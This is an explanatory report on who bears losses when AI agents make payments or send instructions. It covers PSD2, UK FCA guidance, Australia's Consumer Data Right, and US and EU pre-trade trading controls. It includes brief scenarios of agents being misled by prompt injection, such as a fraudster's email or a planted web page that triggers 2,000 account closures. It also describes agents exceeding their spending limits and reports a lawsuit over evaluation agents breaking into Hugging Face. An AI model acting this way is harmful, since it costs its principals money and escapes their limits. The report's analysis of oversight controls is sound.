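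A simple program could stop the purchase beforehand if the mandate put the date in a separate field, which the program could compare with the cart. But Google's first version recorded the request in ordinary language, with optional fields for details such as permitted merchants and an expiry time. Checking ordinary language takes judgment, so the checker might be a second language model, which could misread the request in the same way as the first.

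Signatures also can't correct an error made before anyone signs. If the agent drafts the intent mandate from a conversation and mistakenly writes "Sunday", a user who signs without reading it has formally asked for Sunday.

CEPA, a policy research organisation, reports that Mastercard is also developing systems to record what a user has authorised an AI to do and to verify each step of a transaction.

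### The invoice under a €5,000 limit

Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent permission to pay invoices of up to €5,000 each and €20,000 a month in total. If *s* is the amount the agent has already spent this month, the bank executes a new payment of amount *a* only if:

a ≤ €5,000 and s + a ≤ €20,000

The €4,800 payment passes easily, whoever owns the account. How much the bank can catch depends on what else it receives. The table compares three versions of the permission. The first has only the two limits. The second adds a list of suppliers' account numbers, which a person has to approve. The third adds an invoice that the supplier has signed electronically, as a merchant signs a cart. It assumes the bank checks the signature, the account number, the amount and whether it has already paid that invoice.

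| What goes wrong | Limits only | Limits and payee list | Limits, payee list and signed invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters €48,000 instead of €4,800 | Bank refuses | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
| The agent pays the same invoice five times | Bank refuses the fifth payment | Bank refuses the fifth payment | Bank refuses after the first payment |
| The agent uses the fraudster's account number | Bank pays | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
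| The agent enters €4,980 instead of €4,800 | Bank pays | Bank pays | Bank refuses |
| The supplier bills for goods it never delivered | Bank pays | Bank pays | Bank pays |

The limits catch large errors but do little about small ones. The payee list stops the invoice fraud, provided the agent can't edit the list. The signed invoice catches more, but the bank has to know the supplier's genuine key. A fraudster might then announce a new key instead of a new account number, so a person still has to verify the key when the supplier first registers or changes it. None of the three versions helps with the missing goods, because the evidence is in the manufacturer's warehouse.

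The monthly limit does let the manufacturer state its worst case in advance, which makes the agent easier to oversee. But if the limit resets on the first of each month, a thief could take €20,000 on 31 March and another €20,000 on 1 April. A limit on any 30-day period would prevent this. The loss also depends on how much of the limit the manufacturer normally uses. If genuine invoices have already taken up €15,000, the thief can make only one payment of €4,800. If the fraud comes first, the bank will start refusing genuine invoices later in the month, and someone will probably investigate.

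Some of a bank's usual checks work less well on agents. Many fraud systems raise an alert when an account sends several payments in quick succession. Freshfields points out that an agent can legitimately do this in seconds, so banks will need other signs of fraud, such as a payment that doesn't match the user's original instruction or the agent's past behaviour.

The check on the payee's name also needs adapting. It warns the payer before they authorise a payment, but a person who gave standing permission may have done so weeks earlier, and the warning may reach only the agent. An agent misled by the fraudster's email might make the payment anyway. The manufacturer would be safer if the payment firm blocked every payment with a mismatched name until a person had reviewed it.

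### When an agent's provider needs a payment licence

PSD2's refunds and claims between firms work best when every firm in the chain has a licence. A licensed payment initiation firm must carry insurance and prove that its part of a payment went correctly. A company that only supplies technology generally has neither duty under PSD2, so the kind of company behind the agent matters a great deal to the manufacturer's bank.

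Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, a working paper from Goethe University Frankfurt, distinguish three models. In the first, "protocol-only", the agent uses a payment protocol without a licensed firm in between. If the agent starts transactions from a payment account, this may count as payment initiation, and the provider would then need a licence and the payments would need strong customer authentication. They compare this model to screen scraping, where software logs in with a customer's details and operates the bank's website as if it were the customer.

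In the second model, a licensed payment firm takes part from the start, so PSD2's rules apply to that firm as usual. The third relies on contracts and splits the work between a company that provides the agent and a credentials provider that looks after the payment details. The credentials provider often resembles a pass-through wallet (an app that passes on a customer's card details without holding any money) or a technical service provider, but this resemblance does not exempt the arrangement from regulation. Depending on its design, the arrangement may resemble a payment scheme, or the EU's rules on outsourcing and on the resilience of financial firms' technology may apply.

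Card schemes have a separate process for payments started by the payee, such as when a shop charges a card that a customer has stored with it. Grabowski and Costea also conclude that this process does not solve the authentication problem for payments by an agent, which are not equivalent because the agent acts for the buyer.

They would like the EU's AI Act to add payment agents to its list of high-risk uses. That would put more duties on the agent's provider, but it wouldn't settle who has to refund a lost €4,800. Their classification also leaves out the simple case where the manufacturer runs the agent on its own computers with its own bank login. There may then be no outside firm providing a payment service, and the bank could claim only against its own customer.

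UK regulators look first at what the agent does. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's position that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. A product can also come under regulation later, for instance if an app that only presented general financial information starts making payments. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects licensed payment initiation firms to remain responsible for what their systems do, but says it is unclear who "initiated" a payment when an agent acted autonomously.

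### If a thief steals the agent's credentials

The next three cases assume that a licensed payment firm runs the agent and the manufacturer's bank executes the payments. In the first, a thief copies the agent's token from the payment firm's server and sends €4,800 to their own account. The payment is within both limits, but the manufacturer never consented to it, so it is unauthorised.

PSD2's refund rules therefore apply, so the bank repays the manufacturer and can then claim the money from the payment firm. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 work the same way, but cap the share of the loss that the customer may have to bear at £35 instead of €50.

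The thief's payment looks just like the agent's in the bank's records. But under Article 72 of PSD2, a record of someone using the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment, which helps the manufacturer. Good logs at the payment firm could also help by showing that the agent never produced the instruction.

The outcome is less certain if the manufacturer gave the agent the manufacturer's own bank password. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and the bank could argue that giving a password to an AI agent was gross negligence. If a court agreed, the manufacturer would bear the whole loss. The manufacturer is in a much stronger position if the bank issued a token for the agent.

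### If the agent makes a mistake within its limits

In the second case, the agent believes the fraudster's email and sends the €4,800 itself, under a permission with no payee list. Nobody has stolen any credentials, and the payment is within the limits that the manufacturer agreed to. On the most natural reading it is authorised, so the bank owes no refund. The manufacturer bears the loss unless its contract with the payment firm provides otherwise.

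There are two arguments against this result. First, the manufacturer could say it agreed only to pay genuine invoices, which would make this payment unauthorised. The bank would reply that the permission it received contained two limits and nothing about whether invoices were genuine. PSD2 requires consent in the form agreed between the payer and the provider, which seems to favour the bank. The manufacturer's argument would be stronger if the bank had received a signed mandate naming the supplier and the invoice. More detailed mandates could therefore move some losses onto banks, so banks may be reluctant to accept such mandates.

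The second argument is about who supplied the account number. Article 88 protects providers when the customer supplied the wrong one. But here the payment firm's own agent picked the number, and it's unclear whether that counts as the customer supplying it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may have a claim for a defective payment, and the payment firm may end up paying.

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an arrangement in which the consumer sets an objective, such as buying a product below a certain price, and the agent decides how to achieve it. This causes difficulty because consent to an objective doesn't make clear whether the consumer has consented to a particular payment.

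UK consumers have an additional protection when fraudsters trick them into sending money. According to Freshfields, the sending provider must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving providers split the cost equally. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way, but regulators haven't said so, and the existing scheme covers only fraud in which the consumer was personally deceived. A consumer whose agent bought the wrong washing machine by mistake would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent's provider.

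### If the agent exceeds a limit that nobody enforced

In the third case, the agent sends an instruction for €8,400, and the bank pays it despite the €5,000 limit. If the bank had agreed to enforce the limit, the manufacturer has a good claim to a refund, because it never consented to a payment of that size and the payment was therefore unauthorised. PSD2 requires the bank to refund the amount of the unauthorised payment, which suggests the full €8,400 and not only the €3,400 above the limit. The answer may be different if the manufacturer owed the supplier €8,400, since a full refund would return its money even though its debt had been paid.

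The case is harder if the limit existed only in the payment firm's settings and the bank never received it, because the bank then had no means of refusing the payment. The manufacturer could still argue that the payment was unauthorised, and the bank could refund it and claim against the payment firm. But if the agent's provider has no licence, PSD2 gives the bank no such claim, and the bank would have to rely on a contract or general law. Freshfields calls liability for exceeded spending limits "a central question" and advises financial institutions to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract while the rules remain uncertain.

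Lawyers and bankers discussed the same problem in the United States in November 2026, at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thought AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The panel also noted that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, and that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a purchase.

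The attorney's position makes sense where only the AI provider could have prevented the error, as with the tickets for the wrong day. It is less convincing where the error exceeds a numerical limit that the bank had agreed to enforce. The bank can check such a limit very easily, and it would have less reason to do so if the AI provider always paid. A small AI company might also be unable to pay, and without a licence it might have no insurance.

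A lawsuit in California may help to show how far developers are liable for what their agents do. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case isn't about payments, and OpenAI was running the agents itself, so a ruling may not settle who is liable when a customer runs a developer's model and loses money. But the foreseeability argument could matter to the manufacturer, because prompt injection is a well-known weakness and a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a fraudulent email to mislead its agent.

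### Whether banks should accept an agent's instructions

The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the fullest account. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built or bought an AI system. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs.

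Firms should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. According to Albu, a firm needs to be able to recognise when it is dealing with an agent, find out what the customer has consented to and how far the agent's authority goes, and help the customer after a failed or mistaken transaction. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that a few days later the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

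A bank that accepts these payments may have to refund losses from errors it had no way to detect, but refusing them may break other duties. PSD2 requires banks to treat orders from a licensed payment firm like orders directly from the customer, with no exception for firms that use AI. The UK's rules on payment initiation come from the same directive. Freshfields also asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, might oblige banks to accommodate customers who want agents to make payments for them. It adds that the same duty might sometimes require a bank to restrict agents' access.

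In a consultation published in July 2026, the UK Treasury acknowledged that the current regulations predate AI and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Firms had until 6 October to respond, according to the law firm Linklaters. A&O Shearman reports that the government has already decided to revoke the statutory requirements for strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. The FCA said in March that it would consider whether agents' payments need new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

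The EU's new payment laws are much closer to adoption but do less about agents. *Consent, responsibility and algorithms*, a commentary by the law firm ECIJA, notes that they don't explicitly address purchases decided entirely by software. The laws' spending limits would still help the manufacturer, because its bank would have to offer them even if it had no policy on AI agents.

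## How Australia's law separates instructions from actions

In August 2024, Australia's Parliament passed the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2024*, which has separate rules for giving instructions and for acting on them. The law could cover many jobs a customer might hand to an agent, such as paying invoices, opening a bank account, changing electricity supplier or updating an address with several companies at once. It extends the Consumer Data Right, a scheme dating from 2019 that lets customers of banks and energy companies share their data with accredited firms such as budgeting apps.

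The Act also allows accredited firms to instruct a bank or energy company on the customer's behalf, which is called action initiation. Nobody has sent such an instruction yet, because the minister must first declare which types of action the scheme covers and has declared none. Anyone judging the design therefore has to rely on the text of the law and experience in other countries.

### The instruction layer and the action layer

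The firm that sends the instruction is an accredited action initiator, and the business that carries it out is an action service provider. If a comparison app instructs a bank to open an account, the app's owner is the initiator and the bank is the provider. The decision to open the account may come from the customer or from an AI agent inside the app.

The instruction layer covers the customer's request, the initiator's instruction and the provider's processing of it. The action layer covers performing the action. The minister can make detailed rules for the instruction layer, but under section 56BGA those rules cannot require a provider to perform an action, or not perform it, in a particular way. Existing banking or energy law continues to govern the action layer.

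Under section 56BZA, an initiator must act efficiently, honestly and fairly when it gives an instruction or suggests one to a customer. Licensed financial firms in Australia have a similar duty. Heidi Richards (2026), in *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse*, points out that initiators have no duty to act in the customer's best interests, so an app might be free to recommend a decent account when it knows of a better one.

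Section 56BZB forbids an initiator from sending an instruction that the customer did not validly request. It doesn't mention intent, so a firm whose AI agent invented a request would seem to be in breach even if nobody at the firm knew, and it could face a civil penalty.

The provider's main duty, under section 56BZC, is to carry out a valid instruction if it ordinarily performs actions of that type in its business. Under section 56BZD, it can't charge more than its usual fee for the action, and it can't charge for processing the instruction unless the minister's rules allow it. Companies that the minister names must take part. Like PSD2's rules on equal treatment, these provisions keep banks from obstructing competitors. Banks have more reason to obstruct here, because an instruction to close an account means losing a customer.

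The minister's rules may also let customers demand reports from the initiator on the request and the instruction, and from the provider on how it processed the instruction. Where an AI agent made the decision, the provider's report could let the customer check what the provider received without relying on the agent's owner.

### Moving a savings account

Suppose a customer asks a comparison app to find her a better savings account. The app's AI agent collects her data from Bank A and recommends an account at Bank B. With her consent, the app instructs Bank B to open the account and instructs Bank A to transfer her balance and close her old account. The Australian Treasury's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Measures for Consultation) Bill 2022* (2022), which explains an early draft of the law, gives a similar example with two energy companies.

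| Step | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer consents to the switch | Instruction | The minister's rules can set out how she makes a valid request |
| The app instructs both banks | Instruction | The rules can set out what a valid instruction contains |
| The banks authenticate the customer | Unclear | The rules can cover contact between bank and customer, but banks also authenticate customers under their own procedures |
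| The banks screen for fraud | Unclear | Screening could count as processing the instruction or as part of performing it |
| Bank B checks her identity | Probably action | Anti-money-laundering law already requires this of banks |
| Bank B opens the account and Bank A closes the old one | Action | This is the performance itself |
| The banks tell the app the outcome | Instruction | The draft's explanation includes this message in the instruction layer |

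Authentication is harder at Bank B than at Bank A. Bank A can ask the customer to log in as usual. Bank B has never dealt with her, so it has no password or registered phone to check, and its authentication may be hard to separate from its identity check.

Whether a step counts as part of the instruction or part of the action has legal consequences. Suppose a scammer persuades the customer to have Bank A send her balance to an account he controls. Her request is presumably valid, since she made it herself, but Bank A's fraud screening should have raised an alarm and didn't. If the screening was part of processing the instruction, Bank A may have a defence under the Act's liability shield, which covers processing. If it was part of performing the transfer, the shield doesn't apply. But the minister can make rules about how to screen only if screening belongs to the instruction layer. A bank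 would therefore have reason to argue that screening belongs to the instruction layer when a customer sues it, and to the action layer when the minister proposes a rule.

Timing is also a problem, because if Bank A closes the old account before Bank B opens the new one, the customer may have no account to receive their salary. Richards argues that the rules can't set deadlines for completing an action. This seems right, because section 56BGA excludes rules on performance, and a deadline for opening an account is probably a rule about performance. But her reason, that the Act prohibits the rules from dictating how a provider processes instructions, isn't quite right, since the section expressly permits rules on processing and excludes only those on performance.

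### Richards's case against the design

Richards, who sits on the committee that advises on the scheme's technical standards, argues that an instruction layer separate from existing regulation will work only in the simplest cases. Her argument is about financial regulation in particular and rests mainly on three premises.

There are reasonable arguments for this design. The Australian Treasury wanted one system for sending instructions across very different industries, each of which already has its own laws. If a customer paid a relative through the scheme, for example, her bank would use its existing payment system under the existing rules. A second set of payment rules would duplicate those and might contradict them. The minister would also introduce actions one type at a time, after a public consultation of at least 28 days and after officials had consulted a regulator of that type of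 action.

Richards's first premise is that Australian financial regulation applies to arranging a transaction as well as to executing it. A firm that arranges for someone to open a bank account generally needs a financial services licence, even if it only passes on the instruction. If it helps with a mortgage application, it probably counts as a provider of credit assistance, which brings further duties. Product rules also apply to the instruction layer. The issuer of a financial product must define which customers the product suits, and firms that distribute it must take steps to sell only to those customers.

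This premise is correct, so existing law already applies to the instruction layer that the Consumer Data Right would regulate. But the two sets of rules aren't necessarily incompatible, because the app's owner could hold both an accreditation and a financial services licence, much as a European payment firm needs a licence before it can initiate payments. The main harm is to competition, since small firms may not be able to afford both, and the government wanted the scheme to bring in new competitors.

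Richards's second premise is that a bank can't rely on identity checks by a firm with which it has no suitable agreement. Under the rules of AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, a bank may rely on another firm's identity checks only if that firm is subject to AUSTRAC's reporting rules. The two must also have a written agreement that they review regularly, and the bank must be able to assess how well the other firm's procedures work. But a bank has to accept valid instructions from any accredited initiator, including firms it has never dealt with.

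Section 56FD of the Act creates a contract of sorts by treating each provider and each initiator as having agreed to follow the scheme's binding data standards. These standards cover matters such as the format of an instruction, and the bank can't negotiate the terms, so such a contract is unlikely to satisfy AUSTRAC.

So Bank B has to check the customer's identity itself. For a savings account, this slows the switch, but it also gives Bank B a chance to notice if a thief has deceived the app or the app's AI agent has mixed up two customers. The premise causes a bigger problem for mortgages. Richards cites a rule from Australia's banking regulator that requires banks to treat mortgage brokers as important service providers and oversee them accordingly. It's unclear how a bank could oversee a broker it had not chosen and had no agreement with.

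The third premise concerns liability. Under section 56GC, an initiator that gives a valid instruction, or a provider that processes one, is not liable in civil or criminal proceedings for doing so if it acted in good faith and complied with the scheme and any other laws that the regulations list. Richards infers that financial services law would apply to the instruction layer only if the government listed it. But under section 56GAB, the scheme isn't meant to limit other laws "capable of operating concurrently" with it. She asks which section prevails, and the Act doesn't make this clear.

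The conflict is real but narrower than it first appears. According to a note to section 56GC, the shield doesn't cover performance of the action. The shield also protects only valid instructions, and an instruction that a thief sent with stolen credentials would probably not be valid, because the customer never requested it. Richards asks whether the shield would override Australia's ePayments Code, which makes banks liable for some unauthorised payments. It probably wouldn't override the Code in the case of the thief.

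The customer who made the request herself under a scammer's influence is in a worse position. The Australian Treasury's *Financial Innovation Strategy* (2026) states that the government is strengthening banks' obligations to prevent and detect scams. Bank A could defend a claim under those obligations by arguing that it only processed a valid instruction. The government could rule out that defence by listing the scams law in the regulations before the first type of action goes live. Richards expects it to list consumer credit law, but she doubts that ministers should be able to decide by regulation which long-standing statutes apply.

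Industry exercises support her view that the practical problems are serious. In one, on refinancing a mortgage, participants expected compliance to cost more than building the technology. In another, on switching energy plans, participants concluded that retailers would not rely on customers' consents without "protection from compliance risks". These were planning exercises rather than live trials, and companies that would pay for a new system have a reason to emphasise its costs. The energy result also complicates the criticism of the shield, because retailers want protection before they will act on a stranger's instruction, even though broad protection leaves the customer with fewer claims if something goes wrong.

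Together, the premises show that the Act leaves difficult decisions to rules that nobody has written. They don't show that those rules can't be written, especially for actions like updating an address, which involve no new financial product.

### When the bank may refuse

Richards describes three ways to resolve the conflicts. Regulators could exempt these instructions from existing laws, or the minister could copy the protections in those laws into the scheme's own rules. The third is to let providers refuse instructions that conflict with their other duties. She thinks this "essentially admits defeat", because banks could turn away any firm they had no contract with, and customers would gain little from a system that banks still had to build.

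That objection is fair if the aim is competition, but the power to refuse is essential for overseeing an AI agent, and section 56BZC weakens it. A bank that refuses a suspicious instruction can look much like one trying to keep a customer, and it may have to defend the refusal against a possible penalty. If it carries out the instruction, it complies with section 56BZC and may be able to use the shield for part of any loss. In doubtful cases, a cautious bank may therefore decide that obeying is safer.

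The Australian Treasury tried to leave providers room for judgment. According to its 2022 materials, a provider may apply extra security checks because a third party is involved, as long as they are consistent with its existing practices. The provider may also refuse to act, as long as it doesn't discriminate against instructions that arrive through the scheme.

This works for familiar problems, such as a customer whose identity documents don't match, but AI agents may create unfamiliar ones. Suppose the rules allow standing permission, and 2,000 customers have authorised the comparison app to move their savings whenever its agent finds a better account. A fraudster plants a web page that convinces the agent that Bank A is about to fail, and the agent sends Bank A 2,000 instructions to close accounts in one night. Every instruction is in the right format and comes from an accredited firm.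 Bank A would be wise to pause them, but it has no practice for this situation, and it would be holding up instructions from a firm that is taking its customers.

The wording of the final law may have made this harder. Under the test described in the 2022 materials, a provider would have to act if it would ordinarily perform that type of action "in relation to that consumer". This would have helped Bank B, which ordinarily opens accounts but not for people who fail its identity check. Section 56BZC, as Parliament passed it, refers only to actions of that type in the course of the provider's business. The minister's rules will set criteria for applying this test and could restore the narrower meaning, but until they exist a bank can't know how much freedom it would have to refuse.

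PSD2 also restricts a bank's right to refuse, whereas securities brokers must block certain orders. Australia could combine the two approaches by specifying when a provider may pause an instruction, such as during a sudden surge from one initiator, and how long it has to investigate. A bank could then pause the 2,000 closures without having to prove that its motives were good, but it couldn't use the pause to keep customers indefinitely.

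### No declared actions so far

The government has been slow to put the law into use. When the law passed the Senate in August 2024, the government indicated that it would not "turn on" any type of action until the scheme was on a more sustainable footing, according to the law firm Mallesons' *The Government announces its plans for the CDR* (2024). Eighteen months later, Richards found no draft rules, technical standards or accreditation process. There were still none in May 2026, when Harrison reported in *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* (2026) that account switching was the most likely first use.

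There is no sign of a change since then. Later in May, officials said the scheme's priorities were lower costs, greater uptake and more uses for shared data. The Data Standards Body's *Data Standards Advisory Committee (DSAC) Minutes of the Meeting* (2026) record limited standards work in the near term. The Australian Treasury's September strategy leaves action initiation out of its plans for the Consumer Data Right, although Treasury expects AI agents to increase demand for automated payments. None of the six recent news items listed on the government's Consumer Data Right website up to 10 November 2026 concerned actions. A short list of headlines is weak evidence, but a declaration would require public consultation and a published report, so it would be hard to miss.

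At the event Harrison covered, Ian Oppermann of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which regulates the scheme, suggested that AI agents could help people think about action initiation and about whether delegating authority can do harm.

### New Zealand and Brazil

New Zealand started with payments and is well ahead of Australia. Its Customer and Product Data Act 2025 has applied to the largest banks since 1 December 2025. Customers made 294,000 payments worth NZ$92 million through the regulated system in May 2026, and more than 408,000 worth NZ$130 million in July, according to *Regulated open banking gains momentum* (2026), an update from the business ministry, MBIE. The number of payments rose about 39% in those two months, though some of this growth may have come from customers whose apps moved over from the industry's earlier system.

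Starting with payments avoided several of the problems that Richards describes. A customer who makes a payment already has an account, so her bank has checked her identity and can authenticate her. She isn't buying a new financial product, so nobody has to decide whether it suits her or whether she can afford a loan. The instruction also goes to one bank, and no second company has to open or close anything at the right moment. New Zealand had a practical advantage too, because Payments NZ, an industry body, had already developed technical standards with banks and other firms.

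Payments can still lead to disputes over fraud. A New Zealand customer, like the manufacturer's bookkeeper, can approve a payment to the wrong account. MBIE's figures don't show how many payments were fraudulent or how many the banks refused.

Starting with payments would not solve everything in Australia either. Richards notes that Australians already have PayTo, which lets customers authorise businesses to take payments directly from their accounts, so a second system might add little. Firms that initiate payments would probably also need a licence under planned reforms, but the government had not yet introduced the legislation for them when the Australian Treasury published its strategy in September.

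Brazil has made progress beyond payments, and Richards thinks it may be the only country that has. It is introducing a system for moving personal loans between lenders. Its central bank regulates both consumer credit and data sharing by banks, so it could put the consumer protections directly into the data-sharing rules. The rules require the borrower's existing lender, which has a commercial reason to obstruct the switch, to take part. A new lender, which would take on the risk of the borrower, can choose whether to join. In the savings account example, Bank A would have to let the customer leave, but Bank B could turn her away.

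## Checks on trading orders before they reach the market

PSD2 and Australia's Act mostly limit an executor's power to refuse. US securities law, by contrast, has required stockbrokers since 2011 to block certain orders, even if the customer wants them to go ahead. Trading programs were already sending most of the orders when regulators wrote the rule, so its checks have to be fast enough for a decider that can issue a thousand instructions a second.

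### Orders that bypassed the broker

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker. If a hedge fund uses a program to choose its trades, the fund is the principal and the program is the decider. The broker is the executor, because its membership gives access to the exchange. Each order carries the broker's identification code, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that code.

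By 2010 many brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's code, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), cited a press report estimating that naked access accounted for 38% of trading volume in US shares. A brokerage that wrote to the regulator gave a range of 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have known the exact figure. Customers liked the arrangement because checks take time and some of their strategies depended on being a few thousandths of a second faster than competitors. Some brokers accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own checks.

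The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and the broker is responsible for all of them. Smaller losses had already happened, such as the $6.3 million quarterly loss that Southwest Securities reported in 2009 after another broker, which traded through it, went far over its credit limit.

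### One order under Rule 15c3-5

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Suppose the hedge fund's program now sends its broker an order to buy 10,000 shares at $50, worth $500,000. The rule doesn't fix a sequence for the checks, but a broker could make them as follows:

1. The broker's system confirms that the order comes from a person and an account that the broker has approved.
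2. It checks that the fund may trade this share and that the order meets any legal conditions that apply before entry. For example, the exchange may have halted trading in the share.
3. It compares the price and size with set limits and looks for signs that the order is a duplicate.
4. It adds the $500,000 to the fund's other orders and rejects the order if the total would exceed the fund's credit threshold. When a broker trades with its own money, a capital threshold does the same job.
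5. If the order passes, it goes to the exchange. Once it executes, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately.

The price check catches errors that a limit on value would miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, but the price check can easily reject a bid of $2,000 for a $2 share.

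The reports in the last step show staff accurately how much the fund has bought and let them halt further orders, though the reports can't stop the trade they describe. Staff can look for fraud and market manipulation later, since some patterns only become visible over many trades.

These checks don't test whether the shares are a good investment. If the program orders the wrong company's shares at the market price, the order passes. The broker can make these checks because it knows the market price and the fund's other orders through it. It also has a duty to refuse orders that fail, and it may have to cover the loss if the fund can't pay. A bank under PSD2 usually knows much less about an invoice and has less freedom to refuse the payment.

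### Who controls the checks

The rule puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to monitor them in real time. Only the broker may adjust them, so a fund that wants a higher limit during the day has to ask the broker. The SEC objected to letting customers run the checks because a customer would then be "policing itself".

Brokers can still buy the software for these checks from an exchange or a technology company, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer. They have to investigate whether the software works, and a supplier's assurance isn't enough, even from an exchange. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) add that a broker generally can't give control of the checks to an affiliated broker that trades through it.

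Some firms objected that sophisticated customers had risk software as good as any broker's. The SEC accepted that some did, and it lets customers add stricter checks. But it wanted the broker to control the required checks, because the broker is responsible for the trades. Another commenter warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements. That is a real drawback, although some of those businesses were fast partly because someone else bore the risk of their errors.

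The one limited exception applies when a small broker with its own customers reaches the exchange through a large broker, which sees only the small broker's combined orders. The large broker can then sign a written contract assigning the small one certain regulatory checks, such as making sure that a customer doesn't trade a share it is barred from trading. The large broker must first establish that the small one has better access to the customer's information, and it remains responsible if the small broker does the checks badly. It can't hand over the credit, price and size checks, which don't depend on knowing the final customer.

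Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Several firms wanted a compliance or risk officer to sign instead, but the SEC thought the risks were serious enough to involve the most senior manager. Signing makes it harder for a chief executive to deny responsibility for the checks, though the certificate's value still depends on the firm's review.

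### Why a limit on each order is not enough

Suppose a fault makes the fund's program send 500 orders a minute, each for $1 million. Their prices are normal and the broker allows orders of up to $1 million, so every order is valid. After ten minutes the program has sent 5,000 orders worth $5 billion in total.

A cumulative cap of $50 million, which works like the monthly limit on the manufacturer's payments, stops the orders after 50, or six seconds. But this depends on how the broker calculates the running total. The table shows the result for several methods, assuming that all the orders eventually execute and that the broker learns of each execution 30 seconds after the order goes in.

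| What the broker counts | Orders sent before the flow stops | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Every order, across all exchanges | 50 | $50 million |
| Every order, with a separate $50 million cap at each of five exchanges | 250 | $250 million |
| Executed orders only | About 300 | About $300 million |
| Every order, at 10% of its value | 500 | $500 million |
| No cumulative cap, for ten minutes | 5,000 | $5 billion |

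The SEC requires brokers to count orders toward a customer's limit when the orders enter the market, because a fast program can send many before the first execution report arrives. Brokers may set a separate cap at each exchange, but the caps can't total more than the customer's overall limit. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, and the broker couldn't move an unused allowance from one exchange to another.

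The 10% method is also legal in some circumstances. Certain strategies place many orders and cancel most of them, so counting each one in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders based on a reasonable model of how many are likely to execute, and it expects them to keep checking the model's accuracy. However, a malfunctioning program may not behave as the model predicts. If orders that normally execute one time in ten all execute, the fund has ten times the exposure the cap was meant to allow.

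### The EU's limits and kill function

The EU has similar checks for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range and must work both on single orders and over a period of time. It also requires maximum values and volumes for each order and limits the number of messages a firm may send to an exchange. Firms must set limits on their overall market and credit risk. Another control disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. This control would stop the faulty program even if nobody had chosen a sensible dollar cap.

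In exceptional circumstances, the regulation lets a firm send an order for a specific trade that its own checks have blocked. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the person who wants the trade can't approve the exception alone.

Article 12 requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one faulty program without shutting down the others. Rule 15c3-5 has no separate requirement of this kind. In the row of the table where the broker counts only executed orders, about 250 of the 300 orders would still be open when the cap took effect. A kill function could cancel those that hadn't executed by the time someone used it, but it couldn't undo completed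 trades.

EU law also requires exchanges to run their own checks, separate from the trading firm's. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, which the FCA reproduces in its handbook, requires price collars and limits on order value and volume. These catch some orders that a firm's own checks let through, but each exchange can check only the orders it receives.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning, a year after the Market Access Rule took effect.

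Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code.

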